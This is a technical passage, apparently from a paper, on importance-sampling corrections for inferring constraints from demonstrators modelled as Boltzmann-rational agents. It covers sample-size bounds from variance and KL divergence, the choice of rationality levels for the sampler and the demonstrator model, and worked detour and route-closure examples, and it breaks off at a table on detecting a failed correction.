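By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of n weights misses its true value by more than a fraction ε with probability at most (ρ − 1)/(nε²). For self-normalised estimates of any quantity f with values between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that the mean squared error and the size of the bias are each at most 4ρ/n. They also prove a partial converse. As the target and proposal move apart and ρ grows, the error vanishes if the sample grows faster than ρ^(1+a), for any fixed a > 0, but a sample of only ρ^(1−a) almost certainly gives a large error for some f. The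 converse requires that the weights of target draws don't vary too much relative to their mean, a condition that can fail in high dimensions.

There is also a simple upper limit on ρ. Measure returns from the best trajectory, so that no return is above 0. Every weight is then at most 1, its square is no larger than the weight itself, and therefore

ρ ≤ Zs/Zd.

For a nearly optimal demonstrator, the two sides are almost equal. Both Z(βd) and Z(2βd − βs) are close to the number of trajectories tied for best, and Zs/Zd is close to 1 divided by the sampler's probability of producing one of them. The correction therefore needs many samples when the sampler rarely produces the trajectories that the demonstrator almost always follows. In the detour example with ten decisions, βd = 8 and βs = 2, the sampler takes the direct route at every decision in 28% of its trajectories, so the approximation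 gives ρ ≈ 3.56. The exact value is 3.53.

In *Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the number of samples in the same terms. If q is an upper bound on log(Zs/Zd), correcting in a single step takes on the order of e^q/ε² samples. They show that a chain of intermediate levels can reduce this to roughly q/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

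### When the variance of the return is enough

Taking logarithms turns the formula for ρ into a second difference:

log ρ = log Z(2βd − βs) + log Z(βs) − 2 log Z(βd).

The second derivative of log Z is the variance of the return, so log ρ equals (βd − βs)² times an average of that variance over the levels from βs to 2βd − βs. The average gives most weight to levels near βd and none to the two ends. If the variance hardly changes over this range, then

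ρ ≈ exp((βd − βs)² Var(R)),

with the variance taken at the demonstrator's level. The approximation is exact if the demonstrator's returns follow a normal distribution, because log Z is then quadratic in β.

The approximation is convenient because it needs only one number, but near the optimum the variance of the return can change quickly with β. In the detour example, each decision contributes a variance of 0.000335 at β = 8 and 0.105 at β = 2, about 313 times as much. With βs = 7, the approximation puts log ρ about 8% too low. With βs = 2, it puts log ρ too low by a factor of more than ten. For ten decisions, it predicts ρ ≈ 1.13, when the true value is 3.53. Using the sampler's variance instead would give a far larger error in the other direction, predicting ρ ≈ 3 × 10^16. When the two values of β are far apart, the limit Zs/Zd is a better guide than either estimate.

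### Growth with dimension

Continuous problems often have a return that falls off quadratically around the best trajectory. A robot with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties on its position and effort is the standard case. If a trajectory has d free numbers, such as one torque per time step, then Z(β) is proportional to β^(−d/2), apart from a factor exp(βRmax) that cancels from ρ. Writing k for βd/βs,

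ρ = (k²/(2k − 1))^(d/2).

A demonstrator ten times as rational as the sampler has k = 10, so the number in brackets is 100/19 ≈ 5.26. This gives ρ ≈ 5.3 when d = 2 and about 16 million when d = 20.

A longer task increases d. In Stocking and colleagues' pendulum task, each trajectory involved 300 torque decisions. If the torques were continuous and the return were quadratic in them, the number of samples needed would depend on the ratio of levels as follows.

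| k = βd/βs | ρ with d = 300 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 47 million |
| 2 | 5.5 × 10^18 |

A sampler half as rational as the demonstrator is useless here. The variance approximation would also be inaccurate in this model. With Var(R) = d/(2βd²), it gives log ρ ≈ (d/2)(1 − 1/k)², which predicts ρ ≈ 3,300 at k = 10 and d = 20, about 5,000 times too small. The approximation works only when βs differs from βd by a small fraction of βd.

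Sanz-Alonso and Wang find the same growth in a different problem, estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements. They draw samples from the prior and reweight them to the posterior. As the standard deviation of the noise, γ, shrinks, ρ grows like γ^(−m), where m is the number of measurements. In the quadratic model, βd corresponds to 1/γ². As βd grows with βs fixed, k²/(2k − 1) approaches k/2, so ρ grows like βd^(d/2), which is γ^(−d).

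Their simulations with five unknowns and five measurements agree. For each combination of noise level and sample size, they repeated the estimate 400 times and recorded the largest normalised weight. As the noise fell, a single weight often made up nearly the whole total when they increased the sample size as γ^(−4), but much less often when they increased it as γ^(−6).

The exponent is the number of measurements, which can be smaller than the number of unknowns, so directions that the data don't constrain don't increase the number of samples needed. For a demonstrator, the relevant dimension is likewise the number of independent ways a trajectory can lose return, so a joint that doesn't affect the reward doesn't add to ρ.

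Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for normal distributions also applies when the target and proposal have different centres, as in reward learning when the reward has changed since the observer drew the trajectories. If both distributions have the same spread and the centre has moved by m standard deviations, then ρ = exp(m²). A move of three standard deviations in one dimension gives ρ ≈ 8,100. With a less rational sampler at k = 10, the same move gives only ρ ≈ 3.7, because the sampler's wider spread already covers the new centre. With many dimensions, however, the extra spread itself becomes the main reason ρ is large.

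A sampler more rational than the demonstrator is risky. In the quadratic model, Z(2βd − βs) becomes infinite once βs reaches 2βd, so the weights have infinite variance.

### Sample size from the KL divergence

The estimate can still be good when ρ is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance is often the wrong measure, because it can be enormous even when nearly every batch gives a good answer. They use the KL divergence instead.

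Let D be the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, which is the mean of log w over the target's trajectories, where w is the exact weight. Their Theorem 1.1 has two parts. If n = exp(D + t), the plain estimate of f has a mean absolute error of at most

‖f‖ (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > D + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target and P is the probability under the target. If n = exp(D − t), take f = 1, so that the estimate is simply the mean weight and its true value is 1. The chance that the estimate reaches 1 − η is then at most

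e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − η).

The proof of the second part shows how importance sampling fails. Exact weights average 1 under the sampler, so by Markov's inequality the weight of a single draw exceeds a = exp(D − t/2) with probability at most 1/a. Among n draws, the chance that any weight exceeds a is at most n/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the batch contains only trajectories with weights of at most a, which have very little probability under the target when log weights cluster around D. The estimate is then far too low, although nothing in the batch looks unusual.

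For Boltzmann agents, the log weight is log(Zs/Zd) + (βd − βs)R. Averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories gives

D = log(Zs/Zd) + (βd − βs)R̄d,

where R̄d is the demonstrator's mean return. The standard deviation of the log weight is σ = (βd − βs) times the standard deviation of the demonstrator's return. Theorem 3.1 puts these into the general result. With n = exp(D + rσ), the estimate of Zd has a mean relative error of at most e^(−rσ/4) + 4/r. With n = exp(D − rσ), the chance that it reaches a fraction 1 − η of the true value is at most e^(−rσ/2) + 4/((1 − η)r²).

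About exp(D) samples are therefore necessary and sufficient, up to a factor of e raised to a few multiples of σ. The error bounds are too loose for planning, since 4/r falls below 10% only when r exceeds 40. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they wanted matching upper and lower limits on the sample size and did not try to find the best error bounds.

For long tasks, the threshold becomes sharp on a logarithmic scale. Their Theorem 3.4 covers systems in which log Z grows in proportion to size. In the detour example with βd = 8 and βs = 2, D is 0.1246 per decision, so the estimate of Zd converges if log n grows faster than 0.1246T and fails if it grows more slowly. The theorem excludes levels at which the mean return per step jumps (a first-order phase transition in physics). A demonstrator at such a level might be switching between two different strategies, and its log weights might not settle around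 one value.

### Why the variance can give a much larger number

Jensen's inequality implies that exp(D) is at most ρ. If the variance of the return is the same at every level between βs and 2βd − βs, exp(D) is the square root of ρ.

The difference comes from the squared weights. Trajectories typical of an agent at level 2βd − βs, which is more rational than the demonstrator, account for most of their sum. These trajectories may determine the variance of the estimate even though they contribute almost nothing to the demonstrator's averages.

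Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a pair of binomial distributions that fits the detour model. Over 100 decisions, the sampler chooses at random (βs = 0) and the demonstrator goes direct 70% of the time, so βd = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Then exp(D) is about 3,700 and ρ is about 2.8 million. Trajectories with around 84 direct choices dominate the squared weights, but the demonstrator makes at least that many only about once in 1,000 attempts.

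Still, 3,700 trajectories are not enough. In a batch of that size, the best random trajectory usually has 67 or 68 direct choices. The demonstrator makes more than 67 on about 71% of its trajectories, so the mean weight typically reaches about a third of its true value. With 2.8 million trajectories, the best usually has about 75, and the batch misses roughly a tenth of the demonstrator's probability. Here σ is 3.9, so the factor of e^σ that the theorem leaves undetermined is nearly 50.

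Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that, in the limit of large problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 exactly when w/n converges to 0, where w is the weight of a trajectory drawn from the target and n is the number of samples. So n must be large compared with nearly every weight among the demonstrator's own trajectories, not just a typical one. If log weights are roughly normal with mean D and standard deviation σ, taking exp(D + rσ) samples for any fixed r leaves an error that doesn't vanish.

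To see why, suppose we draw n trajectories from the sampler, and 10% of the demonstrator's probability lies on trajectories with weights above n. The sampler produces each of these at less than 1/n of the demonstrator's rate, so the expected number in the batch is below 0.1. Most batches contain none, and the estimate tends to fall short by at least 10%.

These corrections narrow the practical gap between the two measures. Suppose returns are normal, so D = σ²/2 and log ρ = σ², and an observer can draw at most a billion trajectories. If the sample size has to be exp(D + 2σ), the largest feasible σ is about 4.7. At that σ, ρ is around 6 billion, so the two measures differ by a factor of about six. They differ by many orders of magnitude only for larger σ, where both sample sizes exceed the observer's limit.

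The KL divergence has a clearer advantage when a few extreme weights make the variance infinite. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a normal target with variance 1 and a proposal with variance 1/2, restricted to values above a threshold. In the quadratic model, this corresponds to a sampler exactly twice as rational as the demonstrator, so ρ is infinite. The KL divergence is finite, and without the threshold it is only 0.15. A moderate sample would therefore usually give a reasonable estimate. But they also point out that Theorem 1.1 guarantees only that the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite.

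For a nearly optimal demonstrator with discrete choices, exp(D) and ρ are almost equal. In the detour example with ten decisions, exp(D) is 3.48 and ρ is 3.53. Agents at levels 8 and 14 both nearly always take the best trajectory, so the trajectories that dominate the squared weights are the ones the demonstrator usually takes. An observer in this situation can use ρ without worrying that it greatly overestimates how many samples are needed.

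The choice also depends on what the observer wants to estimate. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, starts from the fact that the KL divergence of n normalised weights from equal weights is at most log n, reached when one trajectory has all the weight. If the true divergence between target and proposal is larger than that, the batch can't represent it. The same argument with the variance of the weights shows that, with fewer than about ρ samples, at least half of all batches either overestimate the total weight or misestimate ρ, the target's mean weight. A batch large enough to estimate Zd may therefore be too small to measure ρ, which matters for detecting failures.

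Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derive a measure that accounts for the required accuracy. Let C(t) be the probability that a demonstrator trajectory has an exact weight of at least t. If the integral of C(t) from 0 to M is at most εM, up to a constant factor, then about M/ε samples are enough to estimate Zd to within a fraction ε. They prove that no method can do better in general. The integral approaches ρ as M grows, so when ρ is finite, M = ρ/ε always works and gives the familiar ρ/ε² samples. A suitable M exists even when ρ is infinite.

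Their results also show that an observer who knows only the KL divergence D needs, in the worst case, on the order of exp(cD/ε)/ε samples, where c is a constant, so halving the error ε roughly squares the sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis get exp(D) instead because they assume that the log weights concentrate. Estimates begin to work at roughly exp(D) samples, and greater accuracy requires more.

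### Whether correcting helps with a constraint

Ranking constraints requires a small relative error in Zd,c. Chatterjee and Diaconis's Theorem 1.3 covers this case, and the only change is to replace the target with its restriction to the event of interest. For a constraint, the new target is the demonstrator under c, and the proposal is still the unconstrained sampler. The KL divergence between them is

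Dc = log(Zs,0/Zd,c) + (βd − βs)R̄d,c,

where R̄d,c is the mean return of the demonstrator under c. If log weights concentrate, estimating Zd,c to a small relative error takes about exp(Dc) trajectories.

Without the correction, the observer samples trajectories at βd and counts those that obey c. These all have the same weight, Zd,0/Zd,c, so their log weights have no spread. Li and colleagues show that the threshold is then exactly this weight, which is also the expected number of trajectories sampled until one obeys c.

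The correction helps when exp(Dc) is smaller than Zd,0/Zd,c. The term Zd,c cancels from the comparison, leaving

log(Zs,0/Zd,0) < (βd − βs) × (mean loss under c),

where the loss is the return that the constrained demonstrator gives up compared with the best unconstrained trajectory, which again has return 0. The left side is the same for every candidate. For a nearly optimal demonstrator, it is the logarithm of how rarely the sampler takes the best route. The right side grows with the harm the constraint does. On a single list, correcting can therefore help with candidates that force a large loss and make the estimates worse for those that force a small one.

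In the detour example with βd = 8 and βs = 2, a closed direct route costs 1 unit of return, so the right side is about 6. The left side is 0.1266 for every decision in the task. The correction should stop helping at around T = 48. The variance gives nearly the same answer. For the weights of trajectories that obey c, with the others set to 0,

ρ = Zc(2βd − βs) Z0(βs) / Zc(βd)²,

which equals 8.39 × 1.1346^(T−1) here.

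| Decisions, T | ρ with correction | exp(Dc) | Counting at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 2,982 |
| 25 | 174 | 167 | 2,982 |
| 47 | 2,790 | 2,590 | 2,982 |
| 100 | 2.3 million | 1.9 million | 2,982 |
| 200 | 7 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^11 | 2,982 |

Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 times as many trajectories as the columns for ρ and for counting show. The number needed for counting doesn't depend on T, because Zd,c/Zd,0 doesn't. The less rational sampler takes a needless detour at about 12% of the other decisions, so on a long task very few of its trajectories resemble the constrained demonstrator's. At T = 200, correcting takes over 200 million times as many trajectories as not correcting.

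The crossover moves when the constraint causes a larger loss. Closing the direct route at two decisions doubles the loss, and the correction then helps up to about T = 96. At T = 47, the correction needs around 19,000 trajectories, while counting needs 8.9 million.

For a candidate constraint away from the best route, the observer should apply the same test to the trajectories that break the constraint. If the constraint closes the detour at one decision, the numbers are the same as in the table, because the trajectories that break the constraint are exactly those that take that detour.

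Beh and colleagues split the cost into two parts that make the trade-off clearer. Let q now be the share of the sampler's trajectories that obey c. Then

exp(Dc) = (1/q) × exp(KL divergence from the constrained demonstrator to the constrained sampler).

The first factor is the number of trajectories per obedient one, and the second is the number of obedient trajectories the correction needs. In the detour example, the first is 8.4 at any T, while the second is 3.1 at T = 10 and about 6 × 10^10 at T = 200. Lowering βs in this example reduces the first factor and raises the second, so an intermediate value is best. The formula also shows that exp(Dc) is never below 1/q. Beh and colleagues prove that a sampler much less likely than the demonstrator to produce the event can't be the more reliable choice. Their calculations for normal distributions also suggest that plain counting may converge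 faster when both methods work.

Lowering the rationality level is an imprecise way to reach a constraint because it adds mistakes everywhere. Li and colleagues instead study a sampler that targets a specific event, in which some function of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The inputs are normally distributed with variance ε, which is the quadratic model with βd = 1/ε. The standard method keeps the variance at ε and moves the centre of the proposal to the most likely point in the event, which here is the best point that obeys the constraint. They prove that the sample size this method needs grows only as the square root of βd, whether measured by variance or by KL divergence. With a flat boundary, the KL figure is 2/e, or 74%, of the variance figure.

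If the observer lowers the level in the same model and keeps βs fixed, the number of samples needed grows roughly as βd^((d+1)/2). In 20 dimensions, the exponent is 10.5 instead of 0.5. Aiming requires the observer to find the best obedient point for each candidate, and the standard guarantees assume that a single point dominates. When those conditions hold, aiming can estimate the probabilities of extremely rare events. In a two-dimensional test with random disturbances at 2,000 time steps, Li and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories per estimate and estimated probabilities as low as 5 × 10^−203.

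Chatterjee and Diaconis also use an aimed sampler in their own example of Theorem 1.3, but the figures they print are wrong. A random agent makes 100 choices, and the event is that at least 90 of them are direct. They give about 10^45 samples for counting and 10^28 for the aimed sampler, which goes direct 90% of the time. Both figures follow from a sign error in the exponent of an approximation. The binomial formula gives a probability of 1.5 × 10^−17, so counting needs about 7 × 10^16 samples, while exp(Dc) for the aimed sampler is about 5. The aimed sampler needs so few samples because most of its trajectories have close to 90 direct choices, which puts them in or near the event. A sampler at a lower rationality level comes close to this efficiency only when the task is short or the constraint forces mistakes throughout it.

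## Setting the rationality levels of the demonstrator model and the sampler

The correction depends on the sampler's rationality level, βs, and the demonstrator's, βd. A poor choice of βs makes the estimates noisier, but a large enough batch still gives the right answer. A wrong βd changes the weights' target distribution, so drawing more samples reduces the noise but doesn't correct the error.

### Estimating βd from recorded behaviour

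If the reward is known, the observer can fit βd by maximum likelihood. For recorded trajectories with average return R̄, the average log-probability is βR̄ − log Z(β), and its derivative is R̄ minus the Boltzmann model's mean return at β. The best fit is therefore the β at which these two returns are equal. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derive the same condition for policies that choose one action at a time. Their algorithm raises β when the demonstrator's return is above the model's and lowers it when it is below.

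This fit goes wrong if a constraint shaped the recordings and the model leaves it out. A constraint that blocks the best route lowers the demonstrator's return, so the fitted rationality level comes out too low. In the detour example with ten decisions, βd = 8 and one direct route closed, the demonstrator takes 1.003 detours on average. An unconstrained agent takes that many at a level of 2.2, so the fit gives 2.2 instead of 8. At that level an agent makes a needless detour at one decision in ten. The ratio Zc/Z0 for the true constraint is then 0.10 instead of 0.000335, so most of the evidence for that constraint is lost before the observer ranks any candidates.

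(A constraint that removes only bad routes has the opposite effect, because it slightly raises the demonstrator's average return. For a nearly optimal demonstrator the change is tiny.)

Fitting β to behaviour recorded without the constraint avoids the problem. Stocking and colleagues did this for their model car, matching β to a person's driving when there was no obstacle to avoid. For the pendulum, they chose β = 0.67 because it best fitted the demonstrations, all of which obeyed the hidden constraint. If the fitted policies ignored that constraint, as the policies used for sampling did, then 0.67 is probably too low. The optimal-control program's poor local solutions could also have lowered the value.

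β can also be fitted using a calibration task, in which the observer tells a person what reward to pursue and records the result. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated grid worlds with four calibration rewards and five pieces of feedback for each. When the simulated person was noisy, the fitted β produced much better rewards than a default of 1, and about as good as the true value did. In a study with seven people, fitting β also helped when learning from demonstrations, which a slippery control interface had made difficult to give.

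The method is limited because people may pursue an assigned reward differently from their own, and because some biases don't behave like noise. For simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the best-fitting β varied between rewards, and fitting it gave no improvement over the default.

If only constrained demonstrations exist, the observer can fit β separately under each candidate and compare the best likelihoods. This is fairer than a single fit that ignores the constraint, but it gives weaker evidence than a known βd. Suppose one demonstration takes the forced detour and goes direct at the other nine decisions. With no constraint, the best-fitting β is log 9 ≈ 2.2, and the demonstration has probability 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.039. Under the true constraint, its probability approaches 1 as β grows. The likelihood ratio in favour of the constraint is therefore about 26, compared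 with 2,982 if the observer knows that βd = 8.

Near-optimal behaviour also contains little information about β. The standard error of the fitted value is roughly 1/√(N Var(R)), where N is the number of recorded trajectories, and the variance of the return is very small near the optimum. In the detour example at β = 8, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes about 12,000 unconstrained decisions, only about four of them detours. With 1,000 decisions there are usually no detours, and the likelihood then keeps rising with β. The observer can still set a lower limit, because a run of 1,000 direct choices would have a probability of less than 5% if β were below 5.8. A sensible response is to rank the candidates at several values of β from 5.8 upwards and see whether the order changes.

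### How a wrong βd changes the ranking

For two candidates a and b that the demonstrations obey, only the partition functions differ, and the derivative of log Z gives

d log(Za/Zb) / dβd = R̄a − R̄b,

where R̄a and R̄b are the mean returns of a demonstrator at level βd under each constraint. If the two constraints cost the demonstrator the same amount, a small error in βd hardly matters. If one costs a full unit more, each unit of error in βd multiplies the odds between them by about e.

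For example, suppose a driver's usual road has a return of 0 and passes over a bridge and through a tunnel. One side road avoids only the bridge, with a return of −1. Forty other routes avoid the tunnel, with a return of −2, and ten of these avoid the bridge as well. The tunnel is closed, and the driver takes one of those ten routes. The demonstration is consistent with either closure, and the partition functions are

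Zbridge = e^−β + 10e^−2β and Ztunnel = 40e^−2β.

| Assumed βd | Mean return if bridge closed | Mean return if tunnel closed | Likelier closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.58 | −2 | Bridge, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 3.4 | −1.25 | −2 | Equal |
| 5 | −1.06 | −2 | Tunnel, by 4 to 1 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −2 | Tunnel, by 75 to 1 |
| 11 | −1.00 | −2 | Tunnel, by 1,500 to 1 |

If only the bridge were closed, a careful driver would have taken the side road, so the longer route suggests that the tunnel is closed. But a careless driver might take any of the many longer routes by mistake, in which case the evidence favours a bridge closure. The favoured explanation changes at βd = log 30 ≈ 3.4.

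A fit that ignores the closure is enough to cause this reversal. Suppose the trip also includes ten ordinary detour decisions, and the driver goes direct at all of them. These decisions multiply both partition functions by the same factor, so the table stays the same. But the whole trip has a return of −2, and an unconstrained agent earns that on average at a level of about 2.0. An observer who used this value for βd would choose the bridge. (A second trip would probably correct the mistake, because three-quarters of the routes around the tunnel cross the bridge.)

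The observer can check for such reversals without new simulations by changing βd in the weights and repeating the ranking, since the trajectories and their returns stay the same. The observer can also use the weighted mean returns to estimate roughly how large an error in βd would change the ranking. At βd = 8, the log ratio in the example is 4.3 and the weighted mean returns differ by 1.0, so the order should change if βd is too high by about 4.3. The exact figure is 4.6.

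### Underestimating and overestimating rationality

Overestimating the demonstrator's rationality is more harmful than underestimating it. In the bridge example, an observer who assumes level 2 when the true level is 8 ranks the closures in the wrong order, but only at odds of 2.3 to 1. An observer who assumes level 8 when the true level is 2 favours the tunnel closure at odds of 75 to 1, although the evidence slightly favours the bridge. The tunnel is in fact closed, but a careless driver's trip doesn't justify that much confidence.

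Ghosal and colleagues found and explained a similar asymmetry in reward learning. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ under the true reward, the model gives it a probability of at most exp(−βΔ), so an observer who overestimates β treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. If the person always chooses optimally, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood answer at any assumed β, though a low β leaves the observer less certain of it. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

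*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with QVIRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards. They picked four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in a grid world, and trained QVIRL with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action.

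With little data, QVIRL did best when its rationality level, β, was set lower than the demonstrator's real one. With more data, the assumed β explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

This advice carries over only partly to constraints. QVIRL's likelihood depends on β and the reward only through their product, so the assumed β matters because of the prior, which fixes the likely size of rewards. A low β gives the demonstrations less influence relative to that prior, which protects against overfitting when demonstrations are few. In constraint inference the reward is fixed, so no prior over rewards can compensate for an error in βd. A low βd still makes the observer more cautious, but it also favors constraints that leave few alternatives, however good those alternatives are. Underestimating βd is a reasonable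 precaution only if the ranking of constraints stays the same at higher values.

### Several demonstrators and several features

Demonstrators often differ in skill. For constraint inference with a known reward, the observer can fit a separate rationality level βk to each demonstrator's unconstrained behaviour. The best candidate then minimises Σ Nk log Zc(βk), where Nk is the number of demonstrations from demonstrator k. The observer can reuse one batch of samples for all demonstrators, since only the exponent (βk − βs)R changes.

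When the reward is unknown, fixing the rationality levels in advance can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* with a choice between two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and several bad ones always take the worse action. The observer assigns each demonstrator a positive β based on their declared quality, then fits a shared reward.

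A positive β means a person takes the better action more than half the time, so the model can fit the bad demonstrators only by assigning the worse action a higher reward. Enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. If the good demonstrator has β = 5 and the bad ones have β = 1, the formula shows that 13 bad demonstrators are enough to reverse the reward by at least half of the largest possible gap.

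Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate each person's rationality level together with the reward, and also allow each person to misperceive the reward. In the two-action case, fitting the levels alone would not help, because the likelihood is highest when the bad demonstrators are modelled as perfectly rational, the good one as random and the reward as reversed. Identifying who is competent requires outside information, such as behaviour under a known reward.

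Kim and colleagues keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount, instead of using a probability model. In one test, each demonstrator crossed a 20-by-20 grid knowing only one of 20 useful portals. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

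The comparison reports only one setting of the maximum-entropy method, β = 1 for everyone, so it doesn't show how the method would perform with calibrated levels. Even good calibration might not have been enough, because not knowing about a portal causes systematic mistakes rather than random noise.

One person can also be careful about some things and careless about others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup upright but pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. They give each feature i its own rationality level βi. A robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't mind the laptop being close or wasn't attending to it. Their robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that take those features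 into account.

An observer who already knows the reward weights θi doesn't face this ambiguity, and can fit each βi by matching the model's average for feature i to the average in unconstrained recordings. If the sampler uses a single level βs, the importance weight becomes exp(Σ (βi − βs)θi fi(ξ)), where fi(ξ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory ξ.

### The best βs matches the demonstrations' average return

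Since the number of samples needed grows roughly as exp(Dc), the best βs is the one that minimises Dc, the KL divergence from the constrained demonstrator to the unconstrained sampler. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing samplers by this criterion in general. For Boltzmann agents,

Dc = log Zs,0 − log Zd,c + (βd − βs)R̄d,c.

Only two terms depend on βs. The derivative of log Zs,0 is the sampler's mean return, R̄s,0, so

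dDc/dβs = R̄s,0 − R̄d,c.

The second derivative of Dc is the variance of the sampler's return, which is positive unless all trajectories have the same return. Dc therefore has a single minimum, at the rationality level where the unconstrained sampler's average return equals the constrained demonstrator's.

The demonstrations come from the constrained demonstrator, so their average return estimates R̄d,c. The best βs is then the value that the observer would get by fitting β to the demonstrations while ignoring the constraint, because maximising the likelihood of data under a family of models is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. This fit gives a misleading estimate of βd, but it selects the unconstrained agent most like the constrained demonstrator, which is what the sampler should be. The observer can therefore choose βs without knowing βd.

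In the detour example with βd = 8 and one direct route closed, the demonstrator takes 1 + (T − 1)/(1 + e^8) detours on average, and an unconstrained agent at level βs takes T/(1 + e^βs). Setting these equal gives the second column of the table.

| Decisions, T | Best βs | ρ at best βs | ρ at βs = 2 | Counting at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 26 | 26 | 2,982 |
| 47 | 3.8 | 123 | 2,790 | 2,982 |
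| 100 | 4.6 | 254 | 2.3 million | 2,982 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 478 | 7 × 10^11 | 2,982 |

With βs fixed at 2, the correction stopped being useful at around 48 decisions, but with the best βs it still needs only about a sixth as many samples as counting at T = 200. The best sampler makes about one detour per trajectory, which can occur at any decision. The chance that a trajectory contains the forced detour and no others is about 1/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718. As long as the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes of its own, the number of samples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. As T increases further, the best βs approaches βd and the method becomes ordinary counting.

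An observer could minimise ρ instead of the KL divergence. The sampler's mean return would then have to match that of a constrained agent at level 2βd − βs. At T = 200, this moves βs from 5.23 to 5.29 and lowers ρ by less than 1%.

The choice of βs doesn't have to be precise. At T = 200, setting βs one unit too high raises ρ to about 670, and setting it one unit too low raises ρ to about 1,100, so even a few demonstrations can give an adequate value. When in doubt, the observer should choose the higher level, because the extra mistakes made by a sampler with a lower level add up over a long task.

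Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a closely related result for their example of a random agent. They consider the probability that at least a share p of the agent's choices are direct, where p is above one half. For a long series of choices, the best sampler for estimating this probability makes each choice direct with probability p, so its mean lies at the edge of the rare event. They note that minimising the variance gives the same answer. Here the sampler is more rational than the target because the rare event requires better choices.

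In practice, the observer can train policies at a few rationality levels and keep the one whose simulated average return is closest to that of the demonstrations. A policy's actual return matters more than its nominal βs, because training may not have reached the intended level. If the demonstrations earn less than a random agent, the rule gives a negative βs, which makes low-return trajectories more likely to be sampled. A sampler aimed at the constraint is then a better choice.

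The rule also applies to the pendulum experiment. If Stocking and colleagues fitted β = 0.67 to the constrained demonstrations using unconstrained policies, they had found a good βs but lacked the separate estimate of βd needed to apply their Theorem 2.

### Candidates that imply different returns

No single βs is best for a whole list of candidates, because the mean return R̄d,c differs between them. The demonstrations' average return is still a good starting point for choosing βs. Every remaining candidate permits the demonstrations, so the best return it allows is at least as high as theirs. A nearly optimal demonstrator would earn close to that best return, so few candidates imply an average return much lower than the one observed. It makes sense to choose βs for the candidates that force the largest losses, since they are usually also the hardest to estimate.

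Suppose a demonstrator makes 200 decisions and takes detours at two of them. The candidates are a closure at either place or at both.

| Sampler level | ρ for one closure | ρ for both closures |
|---|---|---|
| βs = 4.6, matched to two detours | 670 | 64,000 |
| βs = 5.2, matched to one detour | 478 | 89,000 |

The lower level makes the easy candidates slightly harder to estimate but saves more on the hard one.

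A single rationality level works poorly when the implied returns are far apart. If the demonstrator took ten detours in 200 decisions, the matching level would be 2.9. A candidate that closes only one of the direct routes would then have ρ ≈ 500,000, about a thousand times its value at the best level.

The observer can instead divide the batch equally among k rationality levels and pool the trajectories. As in guided cost learning, the denominator of each weight is the trajectory's average probability across all k samplers. This average is at least 1/k of the probability under the sampler that best suits the candidate, so ρ is at most k times what that sampler alone would give.

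To choose the rationality levels, the observer can run a small pilot batch and compute, for each candidate constraint, the weighted mean return of the trajectories that obey it. For constraints away from the best route, the observer can instead use the weighted mean return of the trajectories that break them.

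## Detecting a failed correction from the samples

The formulas for sample size require partition functions that an observer usually doesn't know. In practice, the observer must judge whether the correction worked from a batch of weighted trajectories. This is difficult because the trajectories that would best reveal a failure are the ones the sampler never drew.

### Why a failed correction can look precise

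A common way to judge an average is to estimate its variance from the same data. For exact weights w and a quantity f, the estimated variance is

(1/n²) Σ f(ξᵢ)² w(ξᵢ)² − Iₙ²/n,

where Iₙ is the plain estimate of the average of f. The square root is the estimated standard error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated standard error can mislead, using their binomial example of 100 decisions. The required sample size in that example was about 3,700 based on the KL divergence and about 2.8 million based on the variance. They set f = 1, so the estimate is the mean weight and the true value is 1. For batches of up to a million samples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small, even where the estimate was badly wrong.

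The table shows the same example for batches in which each number of direct choices occurs in its expected number of trajectories, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Trajectories | Most direct choices in the batch | Mean weight (true value 1) | Estimated standard error | Effective sample size | Largest weight's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
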